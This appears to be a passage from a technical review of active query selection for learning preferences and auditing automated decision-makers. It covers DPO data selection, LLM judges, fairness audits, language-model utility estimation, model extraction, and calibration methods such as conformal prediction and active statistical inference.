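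The size of the DPO update from a prompt is provably at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. A prompt with no variance therefore produces no update, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance produces a large one.

In experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance produced better models than training on a random half. The advantage on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length, ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points across two models and two sets of prompts. In another experiment, training on the top 10% of prompts produced a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. The comparison did not include a random 10%, so it doesn't show how much of this result was due to preference variance.

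Guo and colleagues describe the labels in the 10% experiment as human, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, which Melikidze and colleagues describe as a synthetic dataset scored by a judge model. The method also needs a reward model already trained to predict what people prefer. It can reduce the number of new labels for someone who has such a model, but it does not help estimate an unfamiliar decision-maker's preferences from scratch.

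### Pools, budgets and judges

Active selection can only find good pairs if the pool contains them. Oh and colleagues drew each pool from a single model, and they suggest that random pairs from it were already informative enough. Their active method also selected pairs with large gaps, but in the model's own implicit reward, which may be a poor guide to quality. Melikidze and colleagues' pool included responses from very weak and very strong models. When they restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7, less than the gain from random pairs in the full pool. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 9.0 points.

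Active selection saves no computing time when a model judges the responses. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all 30 responses to every prompt took 600 GPU hours, judging them took another 600, and selection took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so it would take about 80 hours for the full set. DRTS needs judgments on only two responses per prompt but has to generate all 30, which comes to about 110 hours for one-sixth of the prompts. Active selection would be far more useful if people did the labelling, because they would compare 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000.

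However, none of these experiments asked people to compare the selected pairs. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons in one test, so a selection rule that works well with the judge may not work well with people. Using a fixed judge model also rules out fatigue and changes in preference during the experiment, which removes some of the conditions that hurt active methods in Keswani and colleagues' simulations. Zhao and Jun's test on recorded human judgments, in which their greedy rule beat random selection, is closer to the problem of estimating a decision-maker.

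## Querying automated decision-makers

The judge models in these experiments are one kind of automated decision-maker. Others approve loans, filter comments or rank job applicants. Such systems are easier to question than people in some ways, because they don't get tired and each answer can cost very little. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, used Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. They also point out that invented cases suit automated respondents better than people, who can find them awkward to judge. A loan program processes an invented applicant with no income and a million in debt like any other.

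An analyst can also repeat a question as often as necessary. If a system returns a wrong answer at random 10% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is wrong only about once in 30,000 questions. Repetition doesn't help with a system that always returns the same output for the same input, but such a system has no response noise to remove. Even its oddest decisions are part of the policy the analyst wants to predict.

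A company can replace its software without warning, and the answers collected so far then describe a policy that no longer exists. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question between updates, the analyst can detect a change by repeating old questions. If an update changes 5% of decisions, repeating 59 randomly chosen questions has a 95% chance of revealing the change.

A language model's answer can also depend on how the analyst words the question and orders the options. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options. If the analyst asks every question in both orders and averages the answers, each option gets 50%. The analyst would conclude that the model is indifferent, although its answers are perfectly predictable.

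### Measuring a disparity without learning the whole rule

A regulator may need to know only the gap between a company's approval rates for two groups. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how few queries are needed to estimate it. They assume the regulator knows what kind of rule the company uses, such as a linear one, and how applicants' features are distributed in each group. The regulator can then calculate the gap any candidate rule would produce, but doesn't know which candidate the company uses.

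Random sampling requires none of this knowledge, but it takes many queries. If a program approves 60% of applicants from one district and 52% from another, estimating the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,700 applicants from each district.

An active auditor instead calculates the largest and smallest gaps among the rules still in the version space. Once these differ by no more than $2\epsilon$, their midpoint is within $\epsilon$ of the true gap. Suppose the program uses one of eight thresholds for the ratio of income to debt. Thresholds 1 to 4 would produce gaps of 7 to 9 points, and thresholds 5 to 8 would produce gaps of 1 to 3 points. A single query at ratio 4 determines the gap to within 1 point, even though four thresholds remain possible.

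Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space $V$ as the number of queries that the best strategy needs in the worst case:

$$\text{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gaps in } V \text{ differ by at most } 2\epsilon \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_{x,y}$ is what remains of $V$ after answer $y$ to query $x$. Always choosing the query that minimises this cost gives the best worst-case performance of any deterministic method, but even approximating the cost is computationally intractable. The practical algorithm guesses a rule, then assembles a set of cases whose answers will either refute the guess or determine the gap. It builds the set by repeatedly finding the rules with the largest and smallest gaps among those that match the guess on the cases chosen so far. The number of queries exceeds the optimum only by factors that grow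 logarithmically with the number of candidate rules and possible cases.

This approach also protects against a company that changes its rule after the audit but keeps its answers on the audited cases. In the example, if the program approved the applicant at ratio 4, any rule the company could switch to would still have a gap of 7 to 9 points. Yan and Zhang call such an audit "manipulation-proof".

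A random sample may not protect an audit against later manipulation. Suppose the rule can treat every applicant in one district separately, and the auditor has queried a random half of them. The estimated approval rate will be accurate, but the company could later change the true rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any of its answers. A few random queries are enough to estimate this rate to within 25 points, however many applicants there are, but a manipulation-proof estimate of the same accuracy requires querying at least half of the applicants.

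If the auditor only wants an accurate estimate, the benefit of active queries depends on how complicated the rule is. For linear rules with $d$ features, when each group's features follow a normal distribution, the number of queries needed is about the smaller of $d$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 2,500, so active selection can help greatly with ten features but not with ten thousand. Yan and Zhang also prove that for very flexible classes of rules, random sampling is close to optimal in the worst case.

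### Bounding the disparity with surrogate models

Language models are too flexible for this theory to guarantee that active learning needs fewer queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) still adapts the idea to them with a method called the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which relies on real systems being easier to audit than the worst case.

BAFA measures the difference in how well a system ranks cases from different groups. Suppose a system gives each online comment a toxicity score. Its AUC for a group is the probability that a random toxic comment about that group scores higher than a random harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for one group and 0.76 for another, the disparity is 0.14. The auditor must already know which comments are toxic and which group each concerns, so BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the labelling work.

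The audit starts with one comment from each combination of group and label, and then repeats four steps:

1. Train two surrogates, which are copies of a small language model called BERT, to match every score received so far to within 0.01. Train one to make the disparity as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
2. Use their two disparities as upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint as the estimate.
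3. Rank the remaining comments by how much the two surrogates' scores differ, with extra weight for combinations of group and label that are under-represented so far.
4. Query the top 16 comments.

If one surrogate scores a comment 0.9 and the other scores it 0.2, the system's real score must differ from at least one of them by more than 0.01. Querying the system on that comment therefore rules out at least one of the two surrogates that set the current bounds. This is a form of query by committee in which the committee is the two most extreme surrogates.

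Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two systems. The first was a toxicity classifier that they had deliberately biased, producing a disparity of about 0.14 on comments from the CivilComments dataset. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies in the Bias-in-Bios dataset. The disparity between how well it identified professors among men and among women was only 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs first fell below the target.

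| Method | CivilComments, error 0.02 | CivilComments, error 0.05 | Bias-in-Bios, error 0.02 | Bias-in-Bios, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| BAFA's bounds, stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Bayesian optimisation without bounds | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Sampling that favours scores near 0.5 | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

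Stratified sampling draws cases at random while keeping the groups in proportion. On CivilComments, it needed 5,956 queries to reach an error of 0.02, 41 times as many as BAFA's 144, though the stratified figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. Most of the reduction came from how BAFA estimates the disparity, since using its bounds with stratified queries cut the number to 457. Choosing the queries actively reduced that by about two thirds, compared with only a third on Bias-in-Bios. Favouring cases with scores near 0.5, which resembles uncertainty sampling, was worse than stratified sampling in all four comparisons.

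At the looser target on Bias-in-Bios, Bayesian optimisation without bounds needed fewer queries than BAFA. That target means little, because the true disparity was at most 0.045 and an auditor could have come within 0.05 by reporting zero without making any queries. The errors after fixed numbers of queries are more informative. After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. After 250 queries, BAFA was ahead, at 0.022 against 0.043. It then hardly improved, and after 1,000 queries its error was 0.018, compared with 0.012 for Bayesian optimisation without bounds.

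BAFA's bounds are guaranteed to contain the true disparity only if some surrogate can reproduce the system's scores and the training finds the most extreme surrogates. The bounds contained the true disparity 95% of the time on CivilComments, where the audited classifier was itself a version of BERT, but only 33% of the time on Bias-in-Bios. When they missed on Bias-in-Bios, the true value was about 0.014 outside them on average, a large error for a disparity of 0.02 to 0.045. The width of the bounds also predicted the size of the error less well there. Hartmann and colleagues therefore call the bounds an "operational proxy" for uncertainty when the surrogate and the system are mismatched. Auditors of commercial models usually face this mismatch, so narrow bounds alone are not a good enough reason for them to stop querying.

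BAFA also saves queries by using more computation. On CivilComments it used about 40 seconds of GPU time per query, or roughly an hour and a half for 144 queries. At Amazon's 2019 price, the 5,800 queries it saved would have cost 58 cents. The method makes more sense when queries are expensive, when the provider limits their number, or when privacy law restricts how much personal data an auditor can send.

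### Estimating a language model's preferences

Researchers also query language models to find out which outcomes they favour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked about each selected pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

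They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Asking about every pair would take too many queries, so an algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about. It first compares every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others and fits the utilities. Then it looks for new pairs whose estimated utilities are among the closest and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far. It queries a random batch of these pairs, refits the utilities and repeats. If too few pairs qualify, it relaxes the conditions and, if necessary, fills the batch with random pairs.

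The first condition works much like uncertainty sampling. The second stops the algorithm from repeatedly querying the same few near-ties, which was the weakness of uncertainty sampling in Zhao and Jun's simulations. Mazeika and colleagues report that the algorithm was more accurate than random sampling with the same number of queries. An optional last step treats the fitted model's confident predictions for unqueried pairs as answers, then refits the model. This adds no information about the language model, and it could hide exceptions to the fitted ranking.

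Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the estimated utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or placed the question after a long software-engineering task. This is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't depend on one wording. But because the correlation is measured across hundreds of very different outcomes, it could be high even if many close choices change with the wording.

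### Several orderings instead of one

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random variation around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge this assumption. They asked seven open-weight models to compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they were, and people by who should be sacrificed in a car accident. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on the ethics of driverless cars. They asked about every pair of the 50 items in each task, using four wordings and both orders.

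Some of the answers formed cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. To test whether such patterns could be random, the researchers used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise would produce. They remained significant when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so a mixture of prompts does not explain them.

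The test is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model than it appears, because the model gives each outcome its own variance, so its predictions can break the rule. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. However, the model cannot produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time, whatever its variances. The example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore stronger evidence against it than the general test.

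Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. For each answer, one ranking applies at random, with its own weight. Three equally likely rankings are enough to create a cycle: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so each wins 67% of the time. Within each ranking $k$, the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

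$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the item's utility in that ranking and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a purely random choice.

The researchers tested this on pairs they had not used to fit the model. In most cases, a model with up to five rankings predicted the answers at least as well as a model with only one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for populations and jokes.

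The number of rankings is harder to interpret. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that different rankings may reflect different values. But four of the seven models appeared to have two or more rankings of city populations, where values play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion. Extra rankings also barely improved forecasts on that task. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

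If a decision-maker has several rankings, an algorithm that assumes only one may misinterpret the answers to its queries. For example, if one ranking strongly favours A, another strongly favours B, and both are equally likely, the answers will split evenly, and Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm would estimate that A and B have similar utilities. Finding the separate rankings may also take many more queries. Chawla and colleagues made at least 9,800 queries for each model and task, and did not test whether active selection could reduce that number.

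### Replicating a classifier

An analyst who can predict all of a system's decisions has in effect copied it. Security researchers call this model extraction and study it because a competitor could use it to copy a product without paying to develop it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that model extraction is essentially active learning with queries the learner constructs, and that progress in one field therefore carries over to the other.

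The experiments used linear classifiers that return only a yes or no. For a classifier with 64 features, an existing active learning algorithm took 900 queries, costing 9 cents, to estimate the weights to within 0.0001, measured as the distance between the true and estimated weights after scaling each set to length 1. This is close to the theoretical minimum for linear policies with $d$ features and error $\epsilon$, since $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ is about 850 queries here. When the classifier flipped 40% of its answers at random, the algorithm needed 36,546 queries, costing $3.65. That is also near the minimum, because each answer then carries only 0.029 bits, so 850 bits would take about 29,000 answers.

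The active methods failed when the system drew slightly different weights for every answer, but an ordinary method that learned from random queries still worked. Preference noise had a similar effect in Keswani and colleagues' simulations.

These results also depend on the classifier being linear. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* why more complex models are harder to copy. If a straight line separates approvals from rejections, any two points on it are enough to determine the whole line, even if they lie far from any real applicant. But if the boundary bends outside the region where real applicants fall, points there reveal little about the boundary inside that region, so someone who doesn't know where the real applicants fall has to explore everywhere.

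Shafran and colleagues tried to copy neural networks that classify photographs and pairs of sentences. They found that access to data like the network's own training data mattered more than the method of choosing queries. With 10% of the original training photographs, a copy reached 79% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original, and with 50% it reached 92%. A method that used no such photographs needed 20 million artificial queries. With 10% of the sentence pairs, a copy reached 78%, compared with 84% for the original. They conclude that the efficiency reported in earlier work was "mostly an artifact of underlying data access".

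They also found that copies trained on the correct labels were about as accurate as copies trained on the system's answers, so the system served mainly as a source of labels. The researchers measured how often each copy classified the photographs and sentences correctly, not how often it agreed with the original, so this finding applies to copying a skill. Someone who wants to predict a biased loan program's decisions cannot replace its answers with records of who repaid, but the point about data still applies. BAFA, for example, chose its queries from about 50,000 real comments or biographies, and an auditor without such a pool would have to build one before querying the system.

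## Whether the estimate's uncertainty is calibrated

BAFA's bounds usually missed the true disparity on the biographies dataset, and estimates of a person's policy can be overconfident in the same way. Active learning makes this overconfidence harder to detect, because the answers available for checking the estimate come from cases the algorithm selected.

### How selection changes the observed rate

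Suppose an estimate gives every applicant in an income band a 70% chance of approval. Half of these applicants are salaried, and the loan officer approves 90% of them. The other half are self-employed, and she approves 50% of them. The estimate is calibrated for the band as a whole, because she approves 70% of its applicants, but it is off by 20 percentage points for each group.

An information-gain rule might query self-employed applicants more often because the candidate policies disagree more about them. If they make up 80% of the queries, the approval rate among the queried cases is

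$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

An analyst who checks the forecast against these answers would conclude that it is 12 points too high. Lowering it from 70% to 58% would match the queried cases but make it 12 points too low for next year's applicants. Active learning bias distorts the estimate itself, but this error can occur without it, because it comes only from checking the forecast on unrepresentative cases.

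Importance weighting corrects the check. It multiplies each answer by its group's share of future cases divided by that group's share of the queries. Salaried applicants get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and self-employed applicants get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625:

$$0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

The correction costs precision, because a few answers now count for a lot. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would carry the same information is

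$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 20 salaried and 80 self-employed applicants, this gives 10,000/156.25, so 100 answers carry about as much information as 64 would. The approximation assumes that answers vary equally in both groups, but the officer's decisions vary more for self-employed applicants, so the loss of information in this example is smaller.

### Queries to a biased judge

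Selection can also expose errors in a source of cheap answers, such as a judge model. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a general formula for this effect. For a comparison $z$, let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus people's probability, and let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The average product of the two under the queried comparisons is

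$$b_{\text{queried}} = b_{\text{reference}} + E_{\text{reference}}\big[(\omega(Z) - 1)\,\delta(Z)\,X(Z)\big]$$

where $\omega$ is how much more common a comparison is among the queries than in the reference population. If $b_{\text{queried}}$ isn't zero, an analyst who treats the judge's answers as human ones will generally estimate the wrong utility weights.

The formula also applies to the two groups of applicants if the 70% forecast takes the judge's place and $X$ is always 1. The errors are −0.2 for salaried applicants and +0.2 for self-employed ones, so they cancel in the whole population. Among the queries, $\omega$ is 0.4 for salaried applicants and 1.6 for self-employed ones, so the last term is 0.12, the same 12 points as before. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the first term, $b_{\text{reference}}$, is zero. If $X$ were −1 for salaried applicants and +1 for self-employed ones,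 it would be 0.2 without any selection.

Calibrating the judge on a random sample before querying it is therefore not enough. Du and colleagues instead estimate the judge's bias together with people's preferences. Their model of the judge is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X\cdot\theta + W\cdot a)}}$$

where $\theta$ holds people's utility weights, $W$ describes features that may sway the judge, and $a$ is the strength of the bias. Statisticians call $a$ a nuisance parameter, because the analyst estimates it only to remove its effect. Doing so uses up some of the information in the answers. What remains about $\theta$ is

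$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}$$

Here $A$ is the information we would have about people's preferences if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much people value accuracy, but the judge may favour long responses. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every pair, the analyst cannot separate the two effects, and $I_{\text{eff}}$ is zero. If the more accurate response is longer in 90% of pairs and shorter in the rest, 36% of the information remains, assuming all comparisons are equally noisy. If it is longer in only half the pairs, no information is lost. Nuisance-adjusted optimal design therefore favours comparisons that reduce the correlation between accuracy and length. It also gives more weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change which responses a trained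 model produces.

Du and colleagues tested it on recorded human judgments from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' responses. They used 17 judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The main measure, proxy policy regret, is the loss from choosing responses by the estimated utilities instead of by a reference estimate fitted to separate human judgments. "Target information" in the table is the same design without the adjustment for bias.

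| Selection method | Mean proxy regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Target information | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |

The adjustment reduced mean regret by 29.1% and did better in 14 of the 15 random splits of the data. Entropy selection, a form of uncertainty sampling, did worse than the methods' initial estimate, which had a regret of 8.86. But the adjusted method's accuracy in predicting people's choices was only 0.05 points higher than random selection's, a difference that would hardly matter for forecasting decisions.

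The method also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge answers to learn what the bias might look like, and the budgets above do not include them. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers, the adjustment made the estimate worse when there was little earlier data, made little difference with roughly 960 earlier examples, and improved it with twice as many.

### Conformal prediction

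Conformal prediction avoids relying on the response model. Instead of a probability, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the split version, which Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, the analyst fits the estimate on some of the answers and keeps others for calibration. Each calibration case gets a score $s_i$ for how surprising the officer's answer was, such as 1 minus the probability that the estimate gave it. For a new case $x$, every possible answer $y$ gets a p-value:

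$$\pi_x(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x,y)}{n+1}$$

The set contains all answers whose p-value exceeds the accepted error rate $\alpha$.

With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, an answer enters the set if at least two calibration scores are as high as its own. If the two highest scores are 0.80 and 0.65, an answer needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.65, or 35%. If the estimate gives an applicant a 90% chance of approval, the set contains only "approve". At 60%, it contains both "approve" and "reject", which means the answer is unclear.

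The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The set misses the officer's answer only when that score ranks first or second, which happens 10% of the time. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. An actively chosen query breaks this condition because the algorithm picked it in response to earlier answers. The calibration answers must also play no part in fitting the estimate, or they would look less surprising than new answers and the sets would be too small.

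Even with exchangeable data, the coverage rate is an average over all cases. If half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, prediction sets that contain the right answer for 98% of salaried applicants and 82% of self-employed ones have 90% coverage overall. If 80% of the queries are about self-employed applicants, coverage falls to about 85%.

Set size is also a crude measure of uncertainty. Two applicants may both get the set "approve" even though the p-value for rejection is 0.10 for one and 0.05 for the other. In classification experiments, Chau and colleagues found that summaries of all the p-values often ranked cases by uncertainty better than set size did.

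### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to data that aren't exchangeable. The method weights each calibration score by the probability that its case would have arrived last, given the whole collection of cases. If the cases are exchangeable, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

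Suppose the 19 calibration cases are a random sample of 10 salaried and 9 self-employed applicants, and the next query is again four times as likely to be self-employed as salaried. Each salaried applicant then has a relative weight of 0.4, and each self-employed applicant 1.6. If the next applicant turns out to be self-employed, the weights add up to 20, and each self-employed applicant, including the new one, holds 8% of the total. The new applicant's score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high, which uses up 8 of the 10 percentage points of permitted error. If the highest calibration score, 0.80, belongs to a self-employed applicant, leaving it out would use another 8 points and exceed the limit. The cutoff therefore rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and the sets become larger to allow for the harder cases, since an answer now needs a probability of only 20% to enter.

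If the new case held more than 10% of the weight, the prediction set would have to include every possible answer to guarantee 90% coverage, which would make it uninformative. This happens under strong selection, when the next query is of a kind that the calibration set barely contains.

In real active learning, each query depends on the earlier answers, so the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the algorithm could have collected the cases, and the number of orders grows factorially. Prinster and colleagues approximate the sum using only the last few steps. They tested this with a Gaussian process that favoured queries where its predictions were most uncertain, and averaged the results over 350 runs. When they included the last three steps, the intervals maintained the target coverage throughout 70 rounds on every dataset. Three baselines lost coverage: ordinary conformal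 prediction, a version that corrects for only one step of selection, and a method that adjusts its intervals after observing misses.

In a second set of experiments, on designing fluorescent proteins, some intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the algorithm could favour particular proteins kept the intervals finite without losing coverage. In all these tests, coverage applies to the next case the algorithm queries. A bank that wants coverage for next year's applicants would need to weight the calibration cases towards them instead.

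### Random calibration cases and known query probabilities

A simpler safeguard is to draw some cases at random and use the answers only for calibration. With $n$ calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a 90% conformal set cannot exclude any answer until $n$ is at least 9. For an officer with time for twenty questions, that is almost half of them. Checking probabilities takes far more cases, about 320 random ones that all received a 70% forecast to estimate their true approval rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

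The analyst can also use the active queries, provided that the algorithm chooses them partly at random and records the probabilities. The analyst then weights each answer by $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the algorithm would request it. Every case needs some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a type of applicant that the algorithm never asks about. A very small chance is also a problem, because at $q = 0.01$ one answer counts a hundred times.

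Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use such weights to keep the error rate of prediction sets below a limit $\theta$ while cases arrive one at a time. They consider a range of possible set sizes, which a single setting controls. For each one, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the sets miss the true answer less often than $\theta$. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

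$$1 + b\left(\theta - \frac{m}{q}\right)$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet, $q$ is the probability of querying the case, and $m$ is 1 if the algorithm queried it and the set missed the answer, and 0 otherwise. If the true error rate is at or above the limit, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a wealth of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the setting is safe. The analyst can check after every case and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test.

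A lower minimum query probability forces smaller bets, because one miss could count many times over. If $\theta$ is 10% and the algorithm queries every case, the largest permitted bet takes the wealth past 20 after 29 cases without a miss. With a minimum probability of 10%, this takes 299 cases. An algorithm that always used this minimum would make about 30 queries over those cases, so it would save no queries. In the paper's simulations and tests on real data, policies that varied the query probability from case to case needed fewer labels than simple baselines.

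### Active statistical inference

For a regulator who wants one average, such as an approval rate, Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine known query probabilities with a model's forecasts. The average could also be the approval rate among all applicants with a 70% forecast, which would make it a calibration check. For $n$ cases with forecasts $f(X_i)$, their estimate is

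$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is the decision, $\pi(X_i)$ is the probability of querying the case, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the algorithm did query it. The first term uses the forecast for every case, and the second corrects it with the answers.

If the analyst wrongly lowers the 70% forecast to 58%, the corrections average +0.32 for salaried applicants and −0.08 for self-employed ones, or +0.12 overall, which brings the estimate back to 0.70. The corrected estimate is correct on average however bad the forecasts are, and poor forecasts only widen the confidence interval.

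The interval is narrowest when the probability of querying a case is proportional to the forecast's root-mean-square error for that type of case. With the original 70% forecast, this error is 0.36 for salaried applicants and 0.54 for self-employed ones, so 60% of the queries should be about self-employed applicants. Compared with random queries, this lowers the variance by only 4%, whereas using 80% raises it by about 20%. The queries that reveal most about a policy can therefore be a poor choice for estimating an average.

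The algorithm also has to estimate how large the errors are. If it wrongly estimates almost no error for some type of case, a surprising answer there will get a very large weight. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing their rule with uniform random selection, which keeps every query probability above a minimum.

The table compares active inference with two kinds of random sampling, one that used the same forecasts and one that used none. It shows how many fewer answers active inference needed for an interval of the same width.

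| Quantity estimated | Saving against random queries without forecasts | Saving against random queries with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

In the first and third rows, most of the saving came from the forecasts, and choosing the queries actively added much less. Active queries even gave wider intervals than random ones when the researchers trained the opinion model on only ten answers and never updated it. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers solved this problem.

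Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether the choice of cases helps when the model keeps learning. They reran the published code on the election survey and found that purely random queries gave slightly narrower intervals than the recommended half-and-half mixture. They then tested a rule that sets the query probability without looking at the current case's features. It quickly settled on the same probability for every case, which they show is the best a rule can do without those features. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, its intervals were about as narrow as those from the uncertainty-based rule. Both rules did better than random queries combined with a model that was never updated, so the improvement probably came from retraining.

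Gains could still be larger for other quantities. Sfyraki and Wang estimated only averages, whereas the biggest saving in the earlier paper was for a regression coefficient. For a coefficient, the best probability of querying a person depends on both the size of the forecast's error and how strongly that person's answer influences the coefficient. For a plain approval rate, though, random queries with a regularly updated model are a sensible default and easier to explain to a regulator.

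### Measured calibration of reward models

Few studies measure the calibration of preference estimates learned from active queries. An early one, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), found mixed results for ensembles of reward models trained on people's choices between summaries of online posts. Once trained on the full dataset, the ensembles gave well-calibrated combined forecasts, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

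Disagreement within the ensemble, which is meant to show where the model lacks knowledge, was much less useful. To test it, Gleave and Irving used a model trained on all the data as a simulated respondent, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. In a separate test on the human answers, three active methods each selected 4,096 comparisons, and none did significantly better than random selection, even though the estimate was well calibrated. The researchers suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

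*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids training separate models. Its method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a posterior over 200 combinations of a neural network's parameters instead of over every parameter. After each answer, it updates this posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. PreferenceEKF can then draw as many plausible reward models as it needs to compute a query's information gain.

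They compared it with four other methods on simulated robot movements, using 60 queries after a start-up set of eight. They measured the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The Brier score also improves when forecasts better distinguish between cases. For the salaried and self-employed applicants, forecasting 70% for everyone gives a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasting 90% for one group and 50% for the other also gives a calibration error of zero, but lowers the Brier score to 0.17. Neither score measures decision calibration, which is whether acting on the forecasts has the expected results.

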